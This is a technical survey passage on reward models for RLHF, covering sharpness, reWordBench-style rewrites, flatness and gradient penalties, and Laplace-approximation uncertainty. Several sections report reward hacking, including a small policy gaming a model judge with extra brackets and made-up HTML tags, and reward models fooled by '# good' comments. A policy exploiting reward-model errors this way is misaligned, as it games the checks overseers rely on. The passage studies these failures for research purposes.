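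Ackermann and colleagues instead measure the probability $P$ that two outputs drawn independently from the policy form a sharp pair, meaning that they lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other and their rewards differ by more than $K$. This measure covers only what the policy produces. If the policy's outputs are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, about three in a million fall beyond $x=0.9$, so $P$ is practically zero until training has moved the policy towards the spike. Independent outputs are also rarely close together when behaviour has many dimensions. Two draws from a standard normal distribution in 2,048 dimensions are about 64 apart, give or take 1, so almost no pairs lie within $\delta = 1$.

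All of these numbers depend on the reward's scale. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the gradient and the drop by ten, so more pairs exceed any fixed $K$. This is harmless when tracking a single reward model through a training run, but comparing reward models requires a common scale, which can be set by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over the same outputs.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning

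For text, a small step along the gradient usually lands between words and corresponds to no sentence, so researchers change the words and measure how the score changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. The transformations should not change which reply is better. Some are mild, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation or renaming the variables in a program. Others are adversarial, such as writing the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one.

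Accuracy fell substantially across ten of the highest-scoring reward models and across different transformations of their inputs, in many cases to below the 50% that guessing would achieve. One of the clearest cases is in RewardBench's math problems, where the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats reduced accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so the models had been relying partly on the format to identify the correct solution.

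Wu and colleagues also tried to flatten the reward. They trained a reward model with an extra penalty on the difference between its scores for a text and for a paraphrase of it, and compared it with a reward model trained in the standard way:

| RewardBench category | Standard: original → transformed | Penalised: original → transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
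| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty made every drop smaller, including drops under transformations not used in training. It also lowered accuracy on the original texts in all four categories. On transformed texts, the penalised model was three to four points more accurate in three categories but less accurate in Safety (73.1% against 75.3%), even though its Safety scores were more consistent. Overall, the flatter reward still seems to have been better to optimise, since replies selected with it or written by models trained on it won up to 59% of comparisons against those from the standard model.

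Wu and colleagues test rankings instead of raw scores because putting a reply in quotation marks might reasonably lower its score for style. If both replies get the quotation marks, the penalty should cancel. Rankings also don't depend on each prompt's overall score level, which human votes leave undetermined. But whether a ranking flips depends on the size of the original gap as well as on sharpness. Two replies that score 3.0 and 2.9 switch order if each score moves 0.06 toward the other, while replies that score 3.0 and 0 keep their order even if each moves a whole point.

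Rewrites may also be large steps in behaviour space. One transformation shifts every letter of the prompt 13 places along the alphabet, which tests whether the model can decode the prompt as much as whether its reward is smooth. Another deletes a random word, which can reverse a warning if the word is "never". Wu and colleagues filter these deletions by requiring a similarity of at least 0.7 between sentence embeddings, but a reversed warning might well pass.

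*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the benchmark to compare training methods on reward models built from several Gemma and Qwen language models. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applies the same kind of test to robots. It keeps a robot's trajectory fixed, rewords the goal, and has a vision-language reward model score how far the robot got. A trajectory counts as a "score crossing" if at least one wording yields a failure-level score and another a success-level score. The crossing rate rises with the number of wordings. If each wording independently has a 5% chance of a failure-level score and otherwise yields a success-level one, the chance of a crossing is 9.5% with two wordings and 40% with ten. ROBORMBENCH therefore also reports how often a rewording changes the verdict given under the original instruction. It measures accuracy separately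 by comparing the average score with a human rating of progress, which is necessary because a reward model that outputs 0.5 for everything would never produce a crossing.

### Sharpness and image quality

Rewrite tests show that reward models can be sharp where they should be flat. To use sharpness as a warning, we also need to know whether the reward is less accurate where it is sharper.

Kim and Sim tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. They trained it to score highly on HPSv2, a reward model fitted to people's choices between images. To do this, they passed the gradient of the score back through the last part of the generation process into the generator's weights. Because this training directly follows the slope of the reward in pixel space, it resembles the search for an adversarial example, a change to an image that is too small to notice but fools a classifier.

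During training they tracked $S_1$, the average one-step drop in HPSv2 score around the generated images. They also scored the images with two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, as substitutes for the true reward. Sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward, so the images tended to score lower on both models when HPSv2 was sharper around them.

These correlations are measured over the course of training, when many things change together. If sharpness rises steadily while image quality falls, the two will be strongly correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. Stronger evidence would come from comparing images from the same stage of training and finding that those in sharper regions are worse. PickScore and ImageReward may also share some of HPSv2's mistakes.

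Kim and Sim then trained on a flattened reward, the lowest score within a small neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{|\epsilon| \le \rho} r(x+\epsilon)$$

On the spiked hill with $\rho = 0.1$, the flattened reward is −0.47 at $x=1$ and −0.005 at zero, so the best behaviour is again at the true peak. For images, the method approximates the minimum with one downhill step in pixel space, in the generator's weight space, or in both. The reward model doesn't need retraining.

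The flattened reward improved the results of all four training methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The largest gain was for AlignProp, which varies how many generation steps the gradient passes through. On the HPSv2 test prompts, its ImageReward score rose from 0.03 to 0.53 and its HPSv2.1 score from about 25 to 32. If the ordinary method had been exploiting false peaks in HPSv2, it would probably have scored higher than the flattened method on HPSv2 and lower on the other metrics. It scored lower on all of them, so at least part of the gain probably comes from more effective optimisation and not from avoiding errors in the reward.

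The evidence is mixed on whether flattening simply keeps the generator close to where it started, as a KL penalty does. One way to check is the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the distance between sets of images. For one method, ReFL, the distance from the untrained generator's images was 48.7 with the flattened reward and 76.4 without it. For another method, DRTune, flattening raised the distance slightly, from 88.8 to 92.9.

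Gains were smaller on the newer Stable Diffusion 3. DRTune with the flattened reward reached a PickScore of 22.41, against 22.33 without flattening and 22.40 for the generator before this training. When Kim and Sim varied the pixel radius alone, 0.01 worked best, and at 0.1 PickScore fell to 22.25, below the unflattened result. They also had 17 people compare the images, but say the study was too small for definite conclusions.

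### From sharp pairs to wrong rewards

Ackermann and colleagues try to prove that sharp regions are wrong regions. They connect the flatness of the policy's training objective to the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

It begins with a policy at a flat maximum, where changing the weights by up to $\mathcal{E}$ lowers the expected proxy reward by at most $\hat L$. Suppose the policy is Gaussian, so that its output is a mean behaviour plus random noise $Z$ of fixed covariance. Changing the weights moves the mean, by a distance of up to about $\mathcal{E}$ times the sensitivity of the mean to the weights. Call the distance covered $D$. Flatness in the weights then implies that moving the behaviour by up to $D$ also costs at most $\hat L$. If the proxy's gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, its slope at the mean behaviour cannot exceed

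$$G = \frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

The slope can grow by at most $\beta$ for each unit of distance from the mean, so at least one member of any sharp pair must lie further than $r = (K/\delta - G)/\beta$ from the mean. This gives $P \le 2\Pr(\|Z\| > r)$.

With $\beta = 1$, $\hat L = 0.02$, $D = 0.2$ and one-dimensional noise of standard deviation 0.1, the slope bound $G$ is 0.28. Any pair steeper than 0.7 per unit must then include an output more than 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so $P$ is at most about 0.00005.

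This part of the argument has two weaknesses. First, a flat maximum limits the slope only if changes in the weights change the behaviour, because a small $D$ makes the first term large. The argument therefore needs a lower limit on $D$, but the proposition gives only an upper limit. Second, the theorem depends on the smoothness constant $\beta$, which limits the proxy's curvature. For the spiked hill, $\beta$ has to be 401, which makes the last term of $G$ alone 32, while the steepest slope on the spike is about 13. The theorem would rule out only pairs steeper than any on the spike, so it does not rule out the spike.

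The rest of the argument concerns the true reward, which they assume to be Lipschitz with constant $L$. Two behaviours within $\delta$ of each other then have true rewards that differ by at most $L\delta$. If the proxy puts them more than $K$ apart, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. The true chance that people choose one over the other is at most $\sigma(L\delta)$, while the proxy predicts more than $\sigma(K)$ for one of them. For a given pair, the extra preference-fitting loss is the KL divergence between the true and predicted vote, which is at least twice the square of the difference between the two probabilities. Averaging over pairs drawn from the policy gives

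$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$, the two probabilities are 0.881 and 0.622. Their difference is 0.258, and the bound is $2 \times 0.0667 \times 0.1$, or about 0.013. This is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from pure guessing. Using the exact KL divergence raises the bound to only 0.022. Even if the proxy gap between two equally good behaviours were infinite, the bound would be only half of $P$.

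Although sharp pairs imply error, a reward model can also be wrong without them. In the earlier example of answer length, the true reward was $x - x^2/2$ and the reward model had learned the line $0.9x$. Between 0 and 2 the true reward has an absolute slope of at most 1, so $L = 1$, and the proxy's slope is only 0.9. There are therefore no sharp pairs with $K > L\delta$ and the bound is zero, although the proxy is 1.8 too high at $x = 2$. Every measure of local sharpness would be constant along this line and so wouldn't reveal where the proxy is wrong.

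### What the gradient penalty does

The training method that Ackermann and colleagues derive from this argument doesn't measure sharp pairs or the curvature of the reward. It maximises

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\, \|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\phi$ the policy's weights. In practice, they compute the policy gradient, move the weights slightly along it, compute the gradient again on the same replies and use the change between the two to estimate the penalty's gradient. This adds little time, because most of the cost is in writing the replies. In one of their experiments generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the policy update took 0.15 seconds with the penalty instead of 0.06.

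The policy gradient can behave quite differently from the reward's own slope. For example, the reward $x$ has a slope of 1, while the reward $\sin(20\pi x)$, a wave that repeats every 0.1, has slopes of up to 63. If the policy's output is normally distributed around an adjustable mean with a standard deviation of 1, its outputs cover many periods of the wave, and the wave's expected reward is practically zero wherever the mean is. The policy gradient is then 1 on the line and almost zero on the wave, so the penalty falls on the gentler reward. The penalty responds to the wave only after the policy has narrowed. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the policy gradient on the wave reaches about 52. The penalty might therefore act late, when a policy is closing in on a narrow peak.

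### Tests on language models

Before trying the explicit penalty, Ackermann and colleagues studied reference resets, a method introduced by other researchers that periodically replaces the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy (usually every 200 steps here). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a gold reward model to evaluate them. After each reset the gradient norm jumped, then fell as the reward levelled off. The policy's sensitivity to random changes in its weights fell with it, as did the reward model's preference loss on the policy's current replies. This is their most direct evidence that flatness and accuracy are linked, although a falling loss can also mean that the replies have become easier to tell apart.

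Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model against human-written summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and improved two of the three other models they tried. The fourth, which already won 82.5% of comparisons, fell to 82.0%. A weaker KL penalty doesn't explain the gains. If $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy after $k$ rounds of fully converged training is

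$$\pi^k(y) \propto \pi^1(y)\, \exp\!\big(k\, r(y)/\beta\big)$$

which is also the best policy in a single round with a penalty of $\beta/k$. For example, five rounds at 0.3 should end up in the same place as one at 0.06. In the experiment the proxy rewards were indeed similar, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. The route therefore mattered as well as the destination. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flatter regions, but they also suggest that each new reference holds the policy near a good region it has already found, which would help even if flatness were irrelevant.

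They then compared the explicit gradient penalty with a KL penalty and with no penalty on two kinds of task. AlpacaFarm consists of general instructions and is scored by the percentage of replies that a language model judges better than a reference reply. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and is scored by the percentage of correct answers. The training reward for GSM8K came from a small language model acting as judge in some runs and from a rule that checks the answer in others.

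| Test and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, model judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, model judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

The gradient penalty performed best every time, with the largest margin when the model judge provided the reward. Without a penalty, the 0.5B policy learned to exploit that judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the gradient norm rose as the policy's true accuracy began to fall. On the summarisation task, a strong gradient penalty brought the reward model's loss below its starting value, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did.

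The sizes of these gains are uncertain. Only the 0.5B mathematics runs used three random seeds. Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the whole AlpacaFarm pipeline three times at 1.5B, and the gradient penalty's win rates were 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%. That spread is much wider than the differences between methods. In the third repetition, which had the most accurate reward model, resets did better than the gradient penalty, at 42.4%. The judge on AlpacaFarm was GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also labelled the comparisons used to train the reward model, so these results don't test agreement with people.

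In theory, the second gradient should use fresh replies from the shifted policy. When Ackermann and colleagues tried this in the summarisation task, the best win rate across four penalty strengths was 53.0%, compared with 58.4% when they reused the old replies. They ran each setting with one seed, so the difference may be partly noise.

The rule-based runs raise the same doubt as Kim and Sim's rising HPSv2 scores. A rule that checks the answer leaves much less room for false peaks, yet the gradient penalty still helped. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to a kind of reward hacking in which the policy focuses on the easier parts of the reward, such as formatting. On MATH, a harder problem set, accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000 without the penalty and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. But a policy can neglect hard problems even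 when every score it receives is correct.

Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, look for flat regions in the policy's weights to preserve rare correct solutions, rather than to address errors in the reward. When a rule rewards correct answers, ordinary training tends to make common correct solutions more common at the expense of rare ones. They calculate the update at a nearby setting of the weights where the loss is higher, and show that under certain approximations this slows the decline of rare solutions. They report that it raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 256 attempts while maintaining single-attempt accuracy. If flat regions preserve variety even under an exact reward, better results from a flatness method don't by themselves show that the sharp regions were wrong.

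### When the true reward is sharp

Ackermann and colleagues' proof relies mainly on the assumption that the true reward changes gradually. They acknowledge that this may fail for reasoning, where only one answer is right. A good reward model has to be sharp wherever a small edit greatly changes the true reward. For example, "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" differ by one character, and adding a single temperature can make a safe account of a chemical reaction dangerous.

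Choosing a distance that puts the two doses far apart, such as distance in a language model's hidden representation, can make the assumption hold. But that distance must separate behaviours wherever the true reward does, and nobody can check that without knowing a good deal about the true reward. Keeping the simple distance and accepting a larger $L$ doesn't help much either. If the right and wrong doses are 0.1 apart and their true rewards differ by 4, $L$ must be at least 40. The theorem then detects a pair at that distance only if their proxy rewards differ by more than 4.

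Flattening can do harm in these cases. Suppose the correct dose earns 4 and every neighbouring dose earns 0, while "ask your pharmacist" and all its close variants earn 1. If the neighbouring doses lie within the radius, the flattened reward is 0 for the correct dose and 1 for the vague reply. Training on it would teach the policy to be vague. Small details often determine whether a reply is safe, so this may help explain the lower Safety accuracy of Wu and colleagues' penalised reward model, but they did not test that explanation.

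A proxy can also be flat and wrong, as in the length example. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty might steer a policy towards a flat region where the proxy is wrong, and could even cause reward hacking. The gradient norm would then be a misleading measure to watch. They did not observe this in their experiments, but they tested only a few kinds of proxy.

The proof also assumes continuous behaviour with Gaussian noise. A language model's reply is made of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so it cannot be moved by 0.01 in some direction. The experiments show that the penalty can work anyway, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

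### The cost of too little separation

Flatness also slows learning if it extends over everything the policy is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on training time that depends on the variance of the reward over the policy's outputs. They also prove that, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible reply, training with a reward model that gets almost every ranking wrong can improve the true reward faster than training with a perfectly accurate one. It is enough for the inaccurate model to score a single good reply far above all the others.

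They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a strong reward model as the true reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of data and made a sixth reward by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order, which kept it perfectly accurate. On a common scale, the squeezed reward had a variance of 0.11, against 0.26 for the true reward and between 0.31 and 0.63 for the proxies. Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, even training on the true reward itself was slower than training on one of the proxies. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and could start to fall.

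The increase in true reward after one training pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own replies. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues had built to be accurate but slow to optimize, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. The figures also apply only to training. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking of replies, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there, however small the gaps between its scores.

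A reward can have high variance across a policy's outputs without being sharp at short distances. For a policy whose outputs have a standard deviation of 1, the straight line $x$ has a variance of 1 and the wave $\sin(20\pi x)$ has a variance of about 0.5, although the wave is up to 63 times as steep. Taking the minimum within a radius of 0.1 turns the wave into a constant −1, but only lowers the line by 0.1 everywhere, leaving its slope and variance unchanged. Flattening over a short radius can therefore remove narrow features without making the policy learn more slowly from broad ones. Dividing all the scores by ten instead makes the measured drop ten times smaller but corrects no ranking errors. It also makes the variance a hundred times smaller, which raises Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time by a factor of 4.6.

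## Uncertainty from the curvature of the likelihood

Sharpness measurements don't detect the error in the length example, but an uncertainty estimate might, since it also depends on which behaviours people have compared. The Laplace approximation is one way to get such an estimate from a single reward model. It uses the curvature of the likelihood, which is how quickly the fit to the votes worsens as the parameters move away from their best values.

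### From votes to a standard deviation

The calculation is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features $z$, so that $r = \theta^\top z$, as in Liu and colleagues' reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, sets it out for this case. Before any votes, each weight has a normal distribution around zero with variance $1/\lambda$. The best parameters $\hat\theta$ then minimise

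$$\sum_i -\log \sigma(\theta^\top x_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2, \qquad x_i = z_i^{\text{winner}} - z_i^{\text{loser}}$$

The next step is to compute the Hessian of this loss at $\hat\theta$:

$$H = \sum_i w_i\, x_i x_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the fitted probability of the recorded choice. Each comparison adds curvature only in the direction in which its two behaviours differ, while $\lambda I$ adds a little in every direction. Close to its minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, so the plausible values of $\theta$ form a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Since the reward is linear in $\theta$, inverting $H$ gives the standard deviation of any behaviour's reward:

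$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

The standard deviation of the reward gap, unlike the Bradley-Terry probability, distinguishes an even split of votes from a lack of data. If two behaviours differ by one unit of a single feature and $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.02 after 10,000 evenly split votes and 1 with no votes.

Many programs minimise the average loss instead of the sum, so they have to multiply $\lambda$ by the number of comparisons before adding it to $H$. The formulas in *RewardUQ* average the loss but sum the Hessian, so $\lambda$ is on a different scale in each. With $\lambda = 1$ and 400 comparisons, this mismatch gives a standard deviation of 1 in a direction about which the comparisons give no information, where the fitted objective implies 0.05.

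### Which comparisons count

The weight $w_i$ falls as the reward gap grows, because one more choice adds little information when nearly everyone would pick the same reply. It is 0.25 for a tie, 0.105 for a gap of 2, 0.018 for a gap of 4 and 0.0003 for a gap of 8. For the same difference in features, one near-tie therefore contributes as much to the curvature as about 14 comparisons with a gap of 4, or 750 with a gap of 8.

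But near-ties provide little information if the two replies are nearly identical, because $x_i$ is then close to zero. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an informative pair needs both an uncertain outcome and a large difference in how the two rewards respond to the parameters. These requirements can conflict. If two behaviours can differ only along one feature that people care about, moving them further apart also widens the gap in reward, which makes the outcome less uncertain. The contribution to $H$ is then largest at a gap of 2.4, where 92% of people agree, the same share as at the most efficient step for measuring the curvature of the hill.

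Feng and colleagues also prove that the error in $\hat\theta$ becomes Gaussian as the number of comparisons grows, with a covariance bounded by a multiple of the inverse of a matrix like $H$. Their proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct and that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true reward.

The weights depend on $\hat\theta$, so every update of the reward model changes all of them. To avoid recomputing the sum, *RewardUQ* omits the weights in its experiments, which is equivalent to setting them all to 1. For 400 near-ties that differ by one unit of a feature, this gives a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.10. For 400 comparisons with a gap of 4, it gives 0.05 instead of 0.35. The framework multiplies every standard deviation by the same adjustable factor, which cannot correct both errors.

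### An example with two features

Suppose feature 1 measures how formal a reply is and feature 2 how much medical detail it contains, with $\lambda = 1$. People have compared 400 pairs that differ by one unit of formality and not at all in medical detail, and their votes split almost evenly. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the first entry of $H$, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

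The standard deviation is about 0.10 for one unit of formality and 1.0 for one unit of medical detail. The second figure comes entirely from the prior.

The calculation also accounts for features that vary together. If the more formal reply had always contained one more unit of medical detail, $H$ would have 101 in both diagonal entries and 100 in the others. The estimated reward of a reply with one unit of each feature would still have a standard deviation of 0.10. For a reply with one unit of formality alone, it would be 0.71, because the two effects could not be told apart from the votes.

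Suppose a policy writes a forged court summons, which the network maps to one unit of formality and nothing else. With the original votes, the summons gets a standard deviation of 0.10, although nobody has judged anything like it. The network has no feature for forgery, so $H$ does not reflect the lack of votes on it. Collecting 40,000 votes on formality would reduce the standard deviation to 0.01 but provide no information about people's opinion of forged summonses.

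### Single rewards and differences

The standard deviation of a single reward is partly a convention. A behaviour whose features are all zero gets a standard deviation of exactly zero, because its reward is zero for every $\theta$, whether or not anyone has judged it. Votes determine only differences in reward, so the uncertainty about a difference is better defined:

$$u(a,b) = \sqrt{(z_a - z_b)^\top H^{-1} (z_a - z_b)}$$

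*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with two replies whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them provides no information about the first feature, which they share. With 400 near-tied votes, each reply's reward has a standard deviation of about 1 when $\lambda = 1$ and about 10 when $\lambda = 0.01$. The difference between the two rewards has a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases, because the unknown contribution of the first feature cancels.

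Methods that combine two separate intervals lose this cancellation. *RewardUQ* computes an upper bound on the probability that people prefer one reply by comparing the top of that reply's interval with the bottom of the other's, and a lower bound by doing the reverse. With $\lambda = 1$ and intervals of one standard deviation either side, the bounds for Zhu and colleagues' two replies would be 12% and 88%, whereas the standard deviation of the difference would give 47.5% and 52.5%. Replies to the same prompt are likely to share many features, so separate intervals will often be far too wide for deciding which reply is better.

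### When a learned reward leads to a good policy

Zhu and colleagues use a similar matrix to study how well a policy does when it is trained on a learned reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Their matrix is the unweighted average $\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. They prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true parameters $\theta^*$ satisfy

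$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I)(\hat\theta - \theta^*)} \;\le\; f, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $B$ limits the length of $\theta$, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the weights $w_i$. The true parameters therefore lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate, which is narrow in directions with many comparisons and wide elsewhere.

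An estimate that is accurate in most directions can still produce a bad policy, because optimisation picks whichever behaviour has the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this with four replies. A has features (1, 1), B (1, 0), C (0, 0) and D (0, 1), leaving out a feature that is zero for all four. The true weights are −1 and 0.1, so D is the best reply. All the votes but one compare A with B, and the remaining vote compares B with C. B's true reward is 1 lower than C's, but B still has a 27% chance of winning that vote. If it does, the maximum-likelihood weight on the first feature is positive, and the policy chooses A or B, losing at least 1 relative to D. The average loss is at least 0.1 no matter how many votes compare A with B.

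The problem is visible in the standard deviation. The table shows the results of the Laplace approximation with $\lambda = 1$ for this example, assuming that B won its single vote and that 4,000 votes between A and B split as the true rewards predict.

| Reply | True reward | Estimate | Standard deviation | Estimate minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
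| B | −1.0 | 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

A policy that maximises the plain estimate chooses A, the second-worst reply. Subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate puts D first. This is a form of pessimism, which lowers a behaviour's score in proportion to the uncertainty about it.

Zhu and colleagues' own version chooses the policy whose worst expected reward within the ellipsoid is highest. If $\bar z$ is the average of the features that a policy produces, that worst case is

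$$\hat\theta^\top(\bar z - v) - f\sqrt{(\bar z - v)^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\bar z - v)}$$

The vector $v$ holds the features of a reference behaviour, so the penalty applies to a difference in reward rather than to a single reward. A suggested choice for $v$ is the feature vector that occurs most often in the data.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times $f$ times the square root above, evaluated at the best policy's features. This bound is useful only if the square root is small. That requirement is the coverage condition, and it means the comparisons must include differences in the direction from the reference behaviour to the best policy. If they include none in that direction, as with medical detail in the earlier example, the bound is too large to be of much use. The comparisons don't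 need to cover every bad behaviour, because a lack of comparisons there only increases the penalty.

With good coverage and a suitably small $\lambda$, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Numerically, the bound is very loose because it contains $1/\gamma$, which is about 57 if reward gaps can reach 4 and almost 3,000 if they can reach 8.

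Nobody judged D in the four-reply example. The votes between A and B constrain its reward only because D differs from C in the same features as A differs from B, and a linear reward makes the two differences in reward equal. The small standard deviation for the forged summons also depends on the reward being linear in the features. If the true reward depends on something outside the features, the guarantee no longer holds.

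It also weakens if training changes the features, as is common for language models. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to rewards that are nonlinear in the parameters, but the extended bound has an extra term that does not vanish even with unlimited data. They leave open whether a better bound exists.

### Laplace approximations for language models

A full Hessian is impractical for a language model. For a reward model with 70 million parameters, storing the distinct entries in single precision would take about 10 petabytes. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, compute the Hessian only for the final layer of such a model, a linear head of about 512 parameters, which gives 131,328 distinct entries. They also point out that the loss of a whole network may curve downwards in some directions,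 in which case the Hessian has no inverse that could serve as a covariance. For a linear head, the $\lambda I$ term rules this out.

Cercola and colleagues use the resulting uncertainty to choose which pairs to label, and update the reward model after every 200 answers. The first 200 comparisons can add curvature in at most 200 directions, so in at least 312 of the 512 directions the uncertainty is still as wide as the prior. At that stage, $\lambda$ determines much of the reported uncertainty.

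In their language-model experiments, they also trained the last two layers of the network, about 6 million parameters. The Hessian covers fewer than one in 10,000 of these. It treats the features as known exactly, although they were partly learned from the same comparisons (1,400 in one experiment and 3,500 in another).

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, include more of the network. They fine-tune the reward model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 512-by-512 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 8,192 numbers instead of 262,144. After ordinary training, they fit a Gaussian over these adapter weights and treat the reward as linear in them:

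$$r_\theta(y) \approx r_{\hat\theta}(y) + g(y)^\top(\theta - \hat\theta), \qquad u(y) = \sqrt{g(y)^\top H^{-1} g(y)}$$

Here $g(y)$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights. For a linear head this gradient is $z$, so the formula is the earlier one with gradients in place of features. Two replies are similar in this sense if the same changes to the adapter weights would change both scores in the same way.

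Yang and colleagues tested the method in a setting like that of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, a proxy with 70 million learned from them, and best-of-N selection chose among up to 12,500 replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Selecting on the proxy score alone eventually lowered the gold score. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation or the variance reduced this overoptimisation about equally well. The effect of the penalty on the proxy score also grew with N, as one would expect if selection increasingly favours replies whose scores are high partly by mistake. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small reward model and a simulated judge.

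Applying the method to each member of an ensemble and averaging gave a further improvement. The formula for the variance of the average assumes that the members' errors are independent, so five members with a variance of 1 each would have an average with a variance of 0.2. But if nobody has compared any forged summonses, all five members lack the same information, and training more members on the same votes does not supply it.

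Other Bayesian designs estimate uncertainty without a Hessian over a trained model's weights. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward as a random variable and infers its distribution from a few demonstrations in the model's context.

### Missing features, other optima and wrong choice models

In the length example, suppose the reward model's only feature is $x$, and 10,000 people compare $x = 0$ with $x = 0.2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the Laplace approximation gives the reward at $x = 2$ as 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The true reward is zero, which is nine standard deviations below the estimate. If we add $x^2$ as a second feature and fit the same votes, the estimate worsens to 2.4, but its standard deviation rises to 3.5. The votes do not determine the reward at $x = 2$, and the first model's standard deviation was small only because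 it assumed that reward is linear in $x$.

The quality of the uncertainty estimate depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. In *RewardUQ*, methods that kept this network fixed did much better when the network had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general language model. A Gaussian over LoRA weights allows for small changes to the features, but only near the ones that training found.

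The Laplace approximation is also local, since it describes the loss around a single optimum. This matters little for a linear head on fixed features, where the regularised loss has only one minimum. A network with trainable layers can have many. Some are duplicates that give the same rewards. For example, reversing the signs of both $A$ and $B$ in a LoRA adapter leaves their product, and therefore every reward, unchanged.

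Other optima can fit the votes equally well but give different rewards to new replies. Suppose formal replies always contain more medical detail, and people prefer them in 73% of 400 votes. One network might learn a single feature for formality and another a single feature for medical detail, with the same fit to the votes. For a reply with medical detail but no formality, a last-layer Laplace approximation gives a reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 0 on the first network and about 1 with a standard deviation of 0.11 on the second, so neither network's uncertainty interval contains the other's estimate.

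The last-layer and LoRA versions also both assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. In the earlier example, occasional random answers shrank a true reward gap of 3 to a fitted gap of 2.28. If the two behaviours in that pair differ by one unit of a feature, the standard deviation falls to 0.017 after 40,000 votes, which puts the true gap 42 standard deviations from the estimate.

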